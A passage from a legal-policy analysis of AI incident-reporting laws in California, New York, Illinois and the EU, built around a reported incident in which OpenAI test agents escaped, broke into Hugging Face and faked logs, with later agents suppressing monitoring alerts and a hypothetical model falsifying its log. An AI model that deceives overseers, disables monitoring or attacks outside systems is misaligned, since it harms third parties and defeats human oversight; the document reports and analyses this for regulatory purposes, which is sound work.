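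The message board is weaker evidence. OpenAI's leaders did not notice it, but the agents seem to have started it to ask one another for missing files, and they may not have been trying to hide it.

The harder issue is the exclusion for evaluations. In July, KQED interpreted the Act as expressly excluding the kind of test OpenAI was running. There is a reasonable case for that reading. The test prompted models to pursue advanced attacks by complex routes, and OpenAI had deliberately weakened the models' safeguards. A hacking test is supposed to get models to bypass security controls, and covering one's tracks is an ordinary part of hacking. A developer could also argue that a narrow exclusion would discourage demanding tests, since developers might have to report every surprising result to the state.

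On the other reading, "this behavior" means deceiving the developer in order to subvert its controls, which the same sentence has just described. OpenAI's test was designed to measure whether a model could find and exploit a weakness in a given piece of software, not to elicit deception. A test of deception would give a model some reason to mislead its overseers and record whether it did so. OpenAI calls the agents' actions unintended and says the test was meant to measure hacking skill rather than the ability to get the answers some other way. KQED similarly summarized the incident by saying that OpenAI had told the models to hack, but not to leave the building.

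The second reading is better. It follows the grammar of the sentence and fits the exclusion's likely purpose, which is to let developers stage deception in a laboratory without reporting every result. That purpose does not extend to deception that nobody staged, particularly when an outside company has been attacked. This reading would also discourage testing less than it might seem, because the requirement of increased catastrophic risk would still rule out minor cases.

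The exclusion also applies only to evaluations, but the agents first sent messages and first accessed the internet without authorisation during training runs in May. OpenAI limited the investigators' work to events between 26 June and 13 July, so their findings cannot establish whether agents were already faking logs in May.

The exclusion applies only to the deception category, though press accounts sometimes treat it as covering the whole Act. If a model escaped from a hacking test and someone died as a result, the developer would still have to report it.

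### Did it show a greater risk of catastrophe?

Even on the better reading of the exclusion, the deception must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". The Act provides no method for measuring that risk and no baseline for the increase.

OpenAI's own description of the break-in is some of the strongest evidence that the risk had grown. The company called it an "unprecedented cyber incident", a "warning shot", and the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation. The agents found previously unknown flaws, divided up the work, and gained administrator access in both companies' systems. The damage could have been far greater if the agents had targeted a hospital network or a power company.

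Much of the evidence on the other side also comes from OpenAI. The main model was a research prototype that the company never meant to release. In tests after the incident, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when OpenAI added the instructions and software it uses with its public models. Some agents refused to take part in the attack. The Act's wording also helps a developer, because the manner of the deception must itself demonstrate the risk. Faked logs may show that a model is hard to supervise without showing that it could kill 50 people.

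That last argument is a little too convenient. Monitoring allows a developer to stop a dangerous model early, so a model that is highly capable at hacking and falsifies its own records is more dangerous than an equally capable one that doesn't. Still, "materially increased" is a matter of judgement, and the developer is the first to judge. OpenAI could defend a decision not to report, though a more cautious company would probably have reported.

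If the category did apply, the due date would depend on when OpenAI discovered the incident. If the discovery is dated to 20 July, when OpenAI made the connection with Hugging Face, the report was due on 4 August. If it is dated to the alert of 27 June, the report was due on 12 July, the day after the agents broke in. A report would have been due before the attack only if the discovery were dated to late May, when there was little sign of deception to report.

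### What the state told legislators

On 10 August two California Assembly committees held a joint hearing on AI and cybersecurity, transcribed in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, asked whether Cal OES had received any reports through its portal. Jonathan Snow, the deputy director responsible for homeland security, replied that the office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic on sharing information, and that the OpenAI incident "did not meet the threshold". He did not say whether the portal had received any reports.

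He also did not say which part of the definition the incident failed to meet. Bauer-Kahan responded by listing thresholds, including computing power, injury or death to 50 people and a billion dollars in damage. Neither mentioned deception, the only category that was seriously debatable. METR did not publish its findings until 26 August, so Cal OES may have formed its view without knowing about the faked logs.

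Bauer-Kahan said it was unclear whether any company was complying with the law, and that it left "gaping holes" in what the state could learn about a serious cyberattack. She overstated one of these holes by saying that a loss of control had to pose a foreseeable risk to 50 people to qualify, when a single injury is enough. But she was right that a large attack with no injuries could fall outside the law. She also expected OpenAI's promised public account to be more useful to the state than anything the law would produce.

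Snow acknowledged that the state had learned of that summer's incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta through voluntary public disclosure. Cal OES had since briefed developers on their reporting obligations. More than seven months after the Act took effect, it was still writing its procedures for handling reports of extreme AI risk. Snow said the office was continuing to evaluate the thresholds.

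A Cal OES spokesperson later told Mission Local that the Act was not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable. That limit is sensible, since the state's emergency office doesn't need a report of every stolen password. But it doesn't address the criticism, because in this case the AI was the attacker and had escaped from the company that was testing it.

At the hearing, Kyla Guru of Anthropic raised a different possible gap in the law. After OpenAI's public disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 of its own test logs and found three cases in which its models had entered real organisations' systems. One of the models was not a frontier model, and she suggested that lawmakers consider whether the computing threshold was too high. Her account is also good evidence that publicity is useful, because OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic's search and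 a confidential report to Cal OES might not have.

### Would the vetoed bill have covered it?

Senator Wiener told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047, the vetoed bill he also wrote, would have covered the incident, and the bill's text largely supports that view.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have required developers to report every "artificial intelligence safety incident" to the Attorney General, defined as an incident that demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm in one of four ways. Two of them fit the break-in well: a model autonomously doing something other than what a user requested, and a critical failure of technical or administrative controls. The definition did not require that anyone be hurt or that the agents deceive anyone.

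The reporting duty had no exclusion for evaluations either, so it would have applied to an unreleased model in a laboratory. Other parts of the bill treated testing differently. For instance, a developer had to assess a model's dangers before using it for anything beyond training or reasonable evaluation.

Wiener's claim is uncertain because the bill still required the incident to increase the risk of a critical harm. Such harms had to be severe, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or from a model's largely unsupervised criminal conduct. The risk requirement in SB 53 poses much the same difficulty. But the earlier bill's test applied to the incident as a whole, and a sandbox failure followed by an autonomous attack on another company fits that test more easily than faked logs do.

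The vetoed bill's deadline might have mattered more than its definition of an incident. The bill would have given developers 72 hours to report an incident after learning of it, or of facts that supported a reasonable belief that it had occurred. On 5 July OpenAI's responders found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal server. If that was already a reportable failure of controls, OpenAI would have had to tell the Attorney General by 8 July, three days before the agents broke into Hugging Face. If the 72 hours began only on 20 July, the report would have been due two days after OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly.

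Early notice might not have prevented anything. The Attorney General would have had three days to understand a technical report and persuade OpenAI or a court to stop the tests. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy group Encode AI, considered the bill's yearly independent audits more important, because they might have revealed weaknesses in the test environment. But the audits were to start in 2026, and an auditor might not have finished the first one by July.

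The Governor's office answered the criticism by pointing to SB 53, which it said was designed to be updated as threats changed. OpenAI, whose leaders had opposed SB 1047, now wants such an update. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) covered the request on 25 August, the day before the company published its technical report. The monitoring duty OpenAI proposed closely fits the Hugging Face attack. But unless legislators also changed the definition of a critical safety incident, a developer could detect a similar attack and still not have to report it.

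### What a report from Hugging Face could have done

Anyone can use the state's portal, so Hugging Face could have filed a report, though on 16 July it would have struggled with the form. It knew the dates and could describe the attack, but it did not know which model had powered the agents or whether the attack came from a developer's internal use. It also could not have explained why the event qualified, because the only plausible category was deception of the developer, and OpenAI held the evidence for that.

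By 21 July Hugging Face could have named OpenAI in a report to Cal OES, but the law's definition of an incident would have been the same, and Cal OES could have left the report unread.

A report could still have been useful if someone had acted on it. Cal OES might have asked the few companies that train frontier models whether any of their tests had contacted Hugging Face between 9 and 13 July. The Act gives the office no power to demand an answer, but OpenAI would have had a reason to search its records sooner. This would have saved a few days at most, since OpenAI made the connection on 20 July. The gain would have been larger if OpenAI had also notified the state of the server compromise of 5 July, because Cal OES could then have compared the two reports soon after the attack.

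It is unknown whether anyone filed a public report. Hugging Face's disclosure mentions law enforcement but not Cal OES, Snow did not directly answer the question about the portal, and such reports are exempt from public records requests.

### The Attorney General's lawsuit

Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation in September and subpoenaed OpenAI in October. A group of 15 states also demanded information from the company, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. On 16 November, Bonta sued OpenAI's foundation and its operating company in San Francisco Superior Court.

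Neither of Bonta's claims rests on SB 53. On unfair competition, IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state accuses OpenAI of making misleading statements about the safety of its testing and of allowing agents into other organisations' systems. The other claim, public nuisance, concerns harm to a community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value. Lecher's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* quotes Bonta calling the incident "entirely foreseeable", and the warnings of May, June and early July are likely to be central to that argument.

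The complaint also contains the best available figure for how many incidents the public had not heard about. It alleges that OpenAI had publicly reported 27 loss-of-control incidents by the time of the suit, but told investigators that there had been more than 80. These were occasions when OpenAI lost control of agents during testing, not necessarily successful attacks. Most of the unpublished incidents may have been minor, and without injuries few of them would have been reportable under SB 53. Even so, the state learned the total from an investigation that followed a public scandal, not from the reporting system it had set up for such incidents.

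Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, remedy the alleged nuisance, return money or property it gained through unfair competition, and give up profits from the alleged misconduct. He also seeks civil penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. A court could count violations in different ways, but if it counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000. The orders and the loss of profits would matter much more to a company of OpenAI's size.

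OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. In a statement to the Associated Press (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026), he pointed to OpenAI's published reports and strengthened safeguards, and said the company would keep working with the Attorney General's office. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

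Two later episodes that the state cites would test SB 53 more clearly than the break-in does. In September, according to the complaint, an agent escaped during a training run and reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours. In October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and turn monitoring off. Neither episode seems to have happened during an evaluation, so the exclusion probably would not apply. OpenAI's duty to report them would depend on whether the agents had used deception and how much catastrophic risk their conduct revealed.

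## New York and Illinois: shorter deadlines and different recipients

New York and Illinois copied most of California's law, including its closed list of critical safety incidents and its rule that the state must review developers' reports but need not review the public's. An event outside California's definition is therefore not covered by any of the three laws. The two newer laws differ from California's mainly in how quickly a developer must report, who receives the report, and how the state might discover a missing report.

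| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a determination, or from facts that support a reasonable belief | 72 hours from facts that support a reasonable belief |
| Recipient of developer reports | Cal OES | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The emergency management agency and the Attorney General |
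| First yearly summary | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |
| Highest penalty for not reporting | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Independent audits | None | None | Yearly from 2028 |

### New York's 2025 bill and its replacement

The New York Legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul wanted changes. Ha (2025), in *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety*, reports that she agreed to sign the original bill that December and legislators agreed to amend it the following year. The law firm Davis Polk describes the amendments as a condition of her approval. The legislature finished passing them on 11 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and Hochul signed them on 27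 March. The amendments, set out in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeal the main text of the 2025 bill and replace it.

The 2025 bill would have required developers to report some events that raised the risk of harm, even if no harm followed. The law firms Alston & Bird and Jones Walker list these events: a model acting autonomously without a user's request, a critical failure of the developer's controls, unauthorised use of a model, and the theft, accidental release or escape of its weights. An event counted only if it demonstrably increased the risk of "critical harm", which meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, according to Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act For AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*. The list closely resembles the one in SB 1047, California's vetoed bill.

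| | Bill passed in June 2025 | Law as rewritten in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Developers that had spent over $100 million on computing to train frontier models | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model |
| Smaller models that developers build by extracting a frontier model's abilities | Covered if this cost at least $5 million | Covered only above the computing threshold |
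| Stolen or leaked weights | Reportable if the risk of critical harm demonstrably rose | Reportable only after death or injury |
| Critical failure of the developer's controls | Reportable if the risk of critical harm demonstrably rose | Not a category of its own |
| Recipients | The Attorney General and the state's homeland security and emergency services division | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |

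The rewrite extended the duty to developers with smaller budgets but greatly shortened the list of things they have to report. Law firms' summaries of the 2025 bill also mention yearly independent audits and protection for employees who raise concerns, but the final text includes neither.

Hochul objected that the bill regulated large-scale models "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She also wanted to match California, and Government Technology quotes her calling the law a "unified benchmark" for the leading technology states. Ha reports that she proposed scaling back the bill after lobbying from the technology industry.

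The complaint about specificity has some merit. "Unauthorised use" might cover anyone who logs in with a stolen password, and a developer would have had three days to decide whether the login demonstrably increased the risk of a hundred deaths. The complaint is much weaker when applied to stolen weights, because a company knows what its weights are and has little left to interpret once it has confirmed that someone copied them.

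By matching California, New York saves developers work. They can analyse an event once for both states and reuse their safety frameworks. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* finds that the two states require identical frameworks. But New York kept its own deadline, so developers still have to follow two timetables.

The argument for the 2025 definition is that it would have warned the state while there was still time to act. Legislators seem to have kept that aim though they dropped the definition. In the final Act's opening findings, they call timely reporting essential for authorities to learn promptly of "ongoing and emerging risks to public safety". A stolen model that has not yet hurt anyone is surely an emerging risk, but its developer would not have to report the theft.

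Neither state could take the Hugging Face break-in into account. New York finished rewriting its law more than three months before the break-in, and the governor of Illinois signed that state's law on 6 July 2026, five days before OpenAI's agents began the attack.

### How the reasonable-belief test works

The New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) starts the 72-hour reporting period when a developer determines that an incident has occurred or has "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has. A developer therefore cannot gain time by delaying its own conclusion once it has facts that would lead a sensible person to believe an incident occurred.

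Suppose a developer confirms on a Monday that an outsider has copied a frontier model's weights. Nothing is reportable yet, because nobody has been hurt. At ten o'clock on Tuesday, a hospital calls with convincing evidence that someone used the stolen model to tamper with its equipment and injured a patient. The company's lawyers then take ten days to make certain that the copy came from the theft. Under the reasonable-belief test, the report is due at ten o'clock on Friday. If the deadline ran only from a determination, the report would be due 13 days after the call.

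New York's statute joins the two starting points with "or", so a developer could argue that the deadline runs from whichever is later. A court would probably reject this reading because a company usually learns the facts before it determines that an incident occurred, so the reasonable-belief test would almost never matter. Illinois avoided the problem by not using the determination as a starting point.

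Even on the stricter reading, the test applies only to facts the developer has learned, and neither state's law imposes a general duty to look for them. The laws also do not settle whose knowledge counts, a problem that OpenAI's handling of its early warnings had already illustrated. Courts often treat what employees learn at work as known to their employer, which would help a state's case, but a company could still argue that a junior engineer did not understand what the facts meant.

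The belief must also cover every part of the legal definition. This is straightforward when a patient is in hospital, but much harder when a model has deceived its developer, because the facts must support a belief that the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. A company can still be arguing about that risk weeks after it has proof of the deception.

Enforcement depends heavily on the company's own records. *New York RAISE Act*, a guide for companies in the *National Law Review*, advises staff to record when relevant facts became known, who assessed the event, and when they made decisions about reporting. A company can use these records to show that it reported on time, but if it reported late, they will be the best evidence against it. The Act does not require such records, so a company that doesn't keep them may be harder to catch reporting late.

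A three-day deadline also means that the first report will often be little more than a guess at what happened. The developer may amend it later but does not have to, so the state could be left with an account that the company's own investigators no longer believe.

### A regulator that developers pay for

New York's reports go to the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), a new part of the Department of Financial Services. The Department regulates banks and insurers, and Davis Wright Tremaine notes that it has enforced cybersecurity rules for almost a decade. The Department is not an emergency service, but New York also adopted California's separate 24-hour rule for imminent danger.

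DIGIT is still small. In September, Spangler (2026) reported in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* that its first full-time employee would be Marc Gilman, a technology lawyer who had headed compliance at an AI security company. According to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*, other Department staff were already working on the law, and the state promised more hires in the following months.

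The Department divides the full cost of running the law, including overheads, among large frontier developers. Bommasani and colleagues had warned that processing incident reports is expensive, but New York taxpayers do not bear that expense, so cost is a poor excuse for leaving public reports unread. The companies might well object if the bill grew, but the Act requires them to pay it.

These companies must also register. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that the state has opened a registration portal and that OpenAI, Anthropic and others must use it by 1 January 2027. Each company must name three contacts to receive the state's inquiries, and DIGIT will publish a list of the registered companies without the contact details. If a member of the public reports an injury, DIGIT will know whom to ask about it, but the Act sets no deadline for the company's answer.

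DIGIT, the New York office, can also adopt whatever rules it needs to implement the law, whereas Cal OES can write regulations only for limited purposes under California's Act, such as designating a federal standard. DIGIT may also consider further reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency. The statute gives information after a critical safety incident as an example. DIGIT could therefore require a full account of causes some weeks after the first report, which would correct any early guess the developer had since abandoned. It could also explain how the two starting points for the reporting deadline fit together, or promise to acknowledge every report from the public.

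It is less clear whether DIGIT could require reports of near misses. The rulemaking power is not limited to critical safety incidents, so its wording arguably allows this. A developer would argue that legislators removed such events from the bill in March 2026 and that an agency cannot put them back.

According to the *National Law Review*, the Department's directions mostly cover what large developers must file. They set the registration date and require summaries of internal risk assessments within 30 days of the end of each quarter, a more precise deadline than the statute gives. They also confirm that developers may amend incident reports. A rule on how DIGIT chooses which reports to read would be more useful to the public, because the statute leaves that choice entirely to the office.

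### What happens to a report in New York

Anyone can report a critical safety incident to DIGIT, and the form collects the same four pieces of information as California's. According to WRFA, the state's announcement invited the public to report "suspected" incidents, which is slightly broader than the statute's wording. The change is sensible because few outsiders could say with confidence that an event met the legal definition.

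DIGIT may pass reports to "other governmental entities", a broader group than California's Act lists. When it does so, DIGIT may take trade secrets and security into account, whereas California's office must strongly consider them. DIGIT must also consider sending reports to the Attorney General, "as appropriate". The statute does not distinguish here between reports from developers and reports from the public, so public reports arguably deserve the same consideration, though in practice DIGIT can consider forwarding only those it chooses to read.

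The broader wording might allow New York to share reports with other states. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes doing this through a secure platform that financial regulators already have. Sharing could be particularly useful to California, because if a developer's time to report started at the same moment in both states, New York could receive its report 12 days before California's was due.

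Confidentiality could make it harder for DIGIT to share incident reports with other governments. The reports are exempt from New York's public records law, and the exemption continues when DIGIT sends a report to another part of government. But New York cannot change the records laws of other states or the federal government. DIGIT would probably want a confidentiality agreement before sending anything sensitive to another state. Within New York, the exemption never expires, and the same is true in California.

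From 1 January 2028, DIGIT must produce a yearly report for the governor and legislative leaders, with anonymised and aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. As in California, it can leave out reports from members of the public that it has not reviewed. WRFA's account of the state's announcement describes a broader document, an annual public report summarising the incident reports DIGIT has received. If DIGIT follows that description, readers will be able to see how many reports the public filed, even though the statute would let it leave them out.

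The yearly report must also include any changes to the law that DIGIT recommends. This corrects a weakness in California's yearly review of definitions, which does not cover critical safety incidents. DIGIT will be responsible for telling legislators if it finds that serious events keep falling outside the definition.

New York also changed the federal equivalence clause. A developer that chooses to follow a designated federal standard must send New York a copy of every incident report the standard requires, at the same time as it sends the original to the federal authorities. New York would therefore still receive these reports, though not on its own form. California has no such rule, so it might no longer learn of incidents once developers switched to a federal standard.

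### New York's penalties, and its missing employee protections

The Attorney General can sue a large frontier developer that fails to report an incident, for up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. If a company hid five incidents and a court counted each as one violation, it could owe up to $13 million in New York, compared with $5 million in California. Smaller frontier developers again face no penalty. Victims cannot sue under the Act, but they keep any rights they have under other laws.

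DIGIT can impose fines itself only for registration violations. After a hearing, it can fine a developer $1,000 a day for failing to file its disclosure statement or to correct false information in it. DIGIT depends on the Attorney General, Letitia James, to act on a missing incident report. Her office announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

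Once a developer has missed the reporting deadline, the maximum penalty is the same whether it reports a day late or never, although a court is supposed to take severity into account. New York lawmakers have proposed a second bill, RAISE Act 2.0, that would apply the same sums per day, so a repeat violation lasting 30 days could cost $90 million, according to PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations*. A company that had missed its deadline would then have a strong reason to report as soon as possible. The bill would also require independent audits by state-licensed auditors, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight, according to safety expert* (2026).

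Unlike California's Act, the final RAISE Act has no special protection for employees, so an engineer in New York who knows about an unreported incident has to rely on the state's general employment law. The Attorney General runs a whistleblower portal for technology workers, which her office publicised in September, according to Spangler. An employee would probably do better to use this portal than DIGIT's separate reporting mechanism, because the portal is meant for whistleblowers and is run by the office that can sue.

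### Illinois: two offices receive every developer report

Governor JB Pritzker said he signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, because Congress and the president had been unwilling to pass similar legislation, according to WTTW's *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's enrolled text, the version sent to him for signature, requires a frontier developer to report a critical safety incident both to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security and to the Attorney General. The developer has 72 hours from learning facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident occurred. Illinois also has the 24-hour rule for imminent danger and, like California, encourages reports about models below the frontier threshold.

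The emergency agency, in consultation with the Attorney General, sets up the reporting mechanism for developers and the public. Both offices must review developers' reports and may review the public's. Having two offices gives a public report two chances of being read, but it also makes it easy for each office to assume that the other is handling the report, and the Act does not assign the job to either. As in the other two states, members of the public who file reports have no right to an acknowledgement or a reply.

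Illinois developers will send every report directly to the Attorney General, the only official who can sue them under the Act, whereas American aviation separates reporting from enforcement. The developers may well let their lawyers write the reports, which would then contain as little as the law allows.

The Illinois Attorney General will have developers' incident reports on file, so if a newspaper or a victim describes an incident, the office can immediately check whether the developer reported it. California's Attorney General can do this only if Cal OES shares its reports, and New York's only if DIGIT does. For enforcement, this direct access is probably the most useful thing Illinois added to the model, and it cost the state almost nothing.

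Illinois's maximum penalties are the same as New York's and again apply only to large frontier developers. The Attorney General can also seek them from a company that fails to have an audit.

Illinois gives employees more protection than either of the other states. Covered employees can report concerns to the emergency agency as well as the Attorney General, whereas California's list of protected recipients leaves out Cal OES. The Act also amends the state's general Whistleblower Act to bar employers from retaliating against any employee who reports a violation in good faith. A payroll clerk who reported that the company had hidden an incident would therefore be explicitly protected.

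The drafters seem to have cited the wrong section when they exempted these employee disclosures from the state's freedom of information law. The exemption covers incident reports and "any covered employee report made under Section 30", but the employee provisions are in Section 20, and Section 30 is about how the Act relates to other laws. A court would probably read the exemption as the drafters intended. Until legislators correct the number, though, someone could request an employee's disclosure and argue that nothing in the Act exempts it.

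Illinois's federal equivalence clause is stricter than the other two because a federal standard qualifies only if it also requires independent audits that are substantially equivalent to Illinois's or stricter. Fewer federal standards are likely to meet that condition, but developers can use one that does to satisfy the whole Act rather than just the reporting section. Illinois did not adopt New York's rule about copies, so its offices could stop receiving reports from any company that switched to a federal standard.

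### When reporting begins in Illinois

Developers in Illinois must report incidents from 1 January 2027. Readers of a summary could mistake this date because the law's provisions start at different times. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), for example, gives January 2027 for the state disclosure requirement and the whistleblower rules and January 2028 for the safety framework and audits, but doesn't list incident reporting under either date.

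The enrolled text is fairly clear that the incident reporting section takes effect when the Act does. The 2028 date appears only in the provisions on frameworks and audits, and the section on incident reports has no date of its own. The Act also has no general effective-date clause, so the state's default date for new laws applies. Davis Wright Tremaine and Digital Policy Alert, an online tracker of technology regulation, both give that date as 1 January 2027.

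Throughout 2027, developers must report incidents to Illinois, but Illinois law does not require them to have procedures for identifying those incidents. This gap should do little harm, because the large companies already need such procedures for California and will need them for New York. The emergency agency does not have to produce its first yearly summary until 1 January 2029, so legislators could wait two years for any official figure on how many incidents the state has reviewed.

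### What an audit could find, and what it would miss

Of the three states, only Illinois requires independent audits. From 2028, each large frontier developer must hire an outside auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result. The developer must give the auditor access to all the materials the auditor reasonably needs, but can require that they be read on the premises and can restrict note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to both state offices.

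The audit does not directly check whether the developer has reported its incidents. The auditor assesses compliance with Section 10 of the Act, on safety frameworks and transparency, while the duty to report incidents is in Section 15. But Section 10 requires a developer to follow its own framework, which must explain how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. An auditor who checks whether staff followed those procedures may come across an incident that they handled wrongly.

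Suppose a company's framework requires staff to escalate any case where a model interferes with monitoring. In March 2028, a model disables an alert during routine work and writes a false entry in its log. An engineer notices, assumes it is a software fault, and files a ticket. In October, the auditor finds the ticket in a sample and records that nobody escalated the case.

The company has learned that a model may have deceived it. If the facts also support a reasonable belief that the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, the 72 hours start no later than when the company reads the auditor's finding. The engineer's ticket is evidence that the 72 hours started in March. When the audit report reaches the Attorney General, the office can check its files for a matching incident report.

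An audit may fail to reveal an incident to the state. An auditor has to describe only "material" deviations from the requirements and may decide that one misfiled ticket is not material. The developer can also redact the published report to protect its trade secrets or cybersecurity, and a passage about a model that disabled an alert is an obvious candidate for redaction. The developer must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it as far as those concerns permit, so the Attorney General might see that something was missing, but the Act entitles the state only to the redacted version.

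An audit is also easier to pass if the company's framework is weak, because the auditor measures the company against procedures it wrote for itself. A company that promised little monitoring could comply fully while missing most of its incidents. The quality of the auditors is uncertain too. Audits in Illinois start two years before the date California's privacy committee had proposed for audits, and Illinois tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", which may not exist yet for this kind of work.

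Deception is probably the hardest kind of incident for an audit to catch. Auditors work from a company's records, so if a model falsifies its logs and nobody notices, the auditor will be reading false records. At OpenAI, two specialist research groups had to look closely at a few weeks of activity, already known to have gone wrong, to establish that agents had faked logs. A yearly auditor covering a whole company is unlikely to look that closely at a week when nothing seemed wrong, and smaller frontier developers will not have an auditor.

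Harm outside the company can also go unnoticed simply because nobody told the company about it. Members of the public can report it through the contact point that Illinois, like California, requires developers to publish. Their messages become part of the company's records, and an auditor checking how the company identifies incidents could reasonably ask to see them. Reports to the state are confidential, and the Act gives auditors no access to them, so someone who wants an auditor to see a complaint should send a copy to the developer.

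## The European Union: separate duties and complaint routes

The EU's AI Act gives developers two separate reporting duties. Under Article 55, the provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk must tell the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, about any serious incident. Article 73 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national market surveillance authorities. A provider is a company that develops a model or system and puts it on the market under its own name. The Act also applies to providers outside the EU if they sell there (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026), so it covers the large American developers.

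In the EU, outsiders can complain through several channels, each with its own rules about who may use it and what they may allege. The EU has no equivalent of California's portal, where developers and the public report the same kind of event through the same link.

### What counts as a serious incident

The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold. The experts who wrote the EU's detailed reporting rules assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow them, but warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years.

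DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, quotes the Act's definition of a serious incident. It is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of these harms:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

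One badly injured person is enough to meet the Act's definition, even if the model never escaped anyone's control. But DLA Piper notes that the Act leaves many of the definition's terms vague or undefined, which industry has criticised.

### The Code of Practice

Article 55 requires providers to report "without undue delay" but does not give a number of days. The numbers are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary set of rules that independent experts drafted for the Commission in 2025. Commitment 9 of the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a copy of the relevant part of the Code, sets these deadlines for the first report:

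| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft or escape of a model's weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days |

The reporting period starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved, even indirectly. The company must report if it suspects a causal link "with reasonable likelihood". It doesn't need proof that the model caused the harm.

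Suppose attackers destroy a power company's transformers on 3 March 2027 and leave a region without electricity for weeks. On 8 March, an AI developer that has signed the Code finds that the attackers used its model to write their software. Humans carried out the attack, but the model contributed at least indirectly, so the first report is due on 10 March. If the attackers had used the model only to translate an email, the developer could reasonably doubt that the model had helped cause the damage.

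The first report must cover the dates, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model and the evidence of its involvement, the company's response, and any action the company recommends to the authorities. The company can leave gaps if it records what it does not yet know. Until the incident is resolved, the company must send an update at least every four weeks, which in this example means by 7 April and 5 May. A final report is due within 60 days after the incident is resolved. If the company finished its corrective measures on 20 May, it would have until 19 July.

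The final report must also analyse the root cause, including the inputs and outputs that led to the incident and any safeguards that failed. The American states require much less. However, an incident counts as resolved only when the company has taken corrective measures, so a company that is slow to fix a problem also postpones its final report. The monthly updates partly make up for this delay by showing the AI Office that the work is unfinished.

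The Code also commits signatories to looking for incidents by reviewing police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases, which makes it harder for a company to miss publicly reported harm. Signatories must also help users and other outsiders to report incidents, by telling them about "direct reporting channels, if available". A company can easily tell users about its own contact form, but it is less clear what it should tell them about the AI Office, which has no form for this purpose.

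Under the Code, a company's report on a serious incident must include any pattern its monitoring reveals that is probably connected to the incident, such as a series of near misses. The company does not have to report a near miss that is unconnected to a serious incident.

The Code's five-day deadline for reporting cybersecurity breaches is hard to reconcile with the Act's definition of a serious incident, which does not mention theft. Someone might steal a model's weights without injuring anyone or damaging property, and the Code provides that the Act's definitions prevail over its own wording. A company could therefore argue that it doesn't have to report a theft until harm follows. The better reading is that a signatory promised to report serious breaches and should do so, but the AI Office might struggle to fine a company for breaking a promise that goes further than the law.

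### Providers that did not sign

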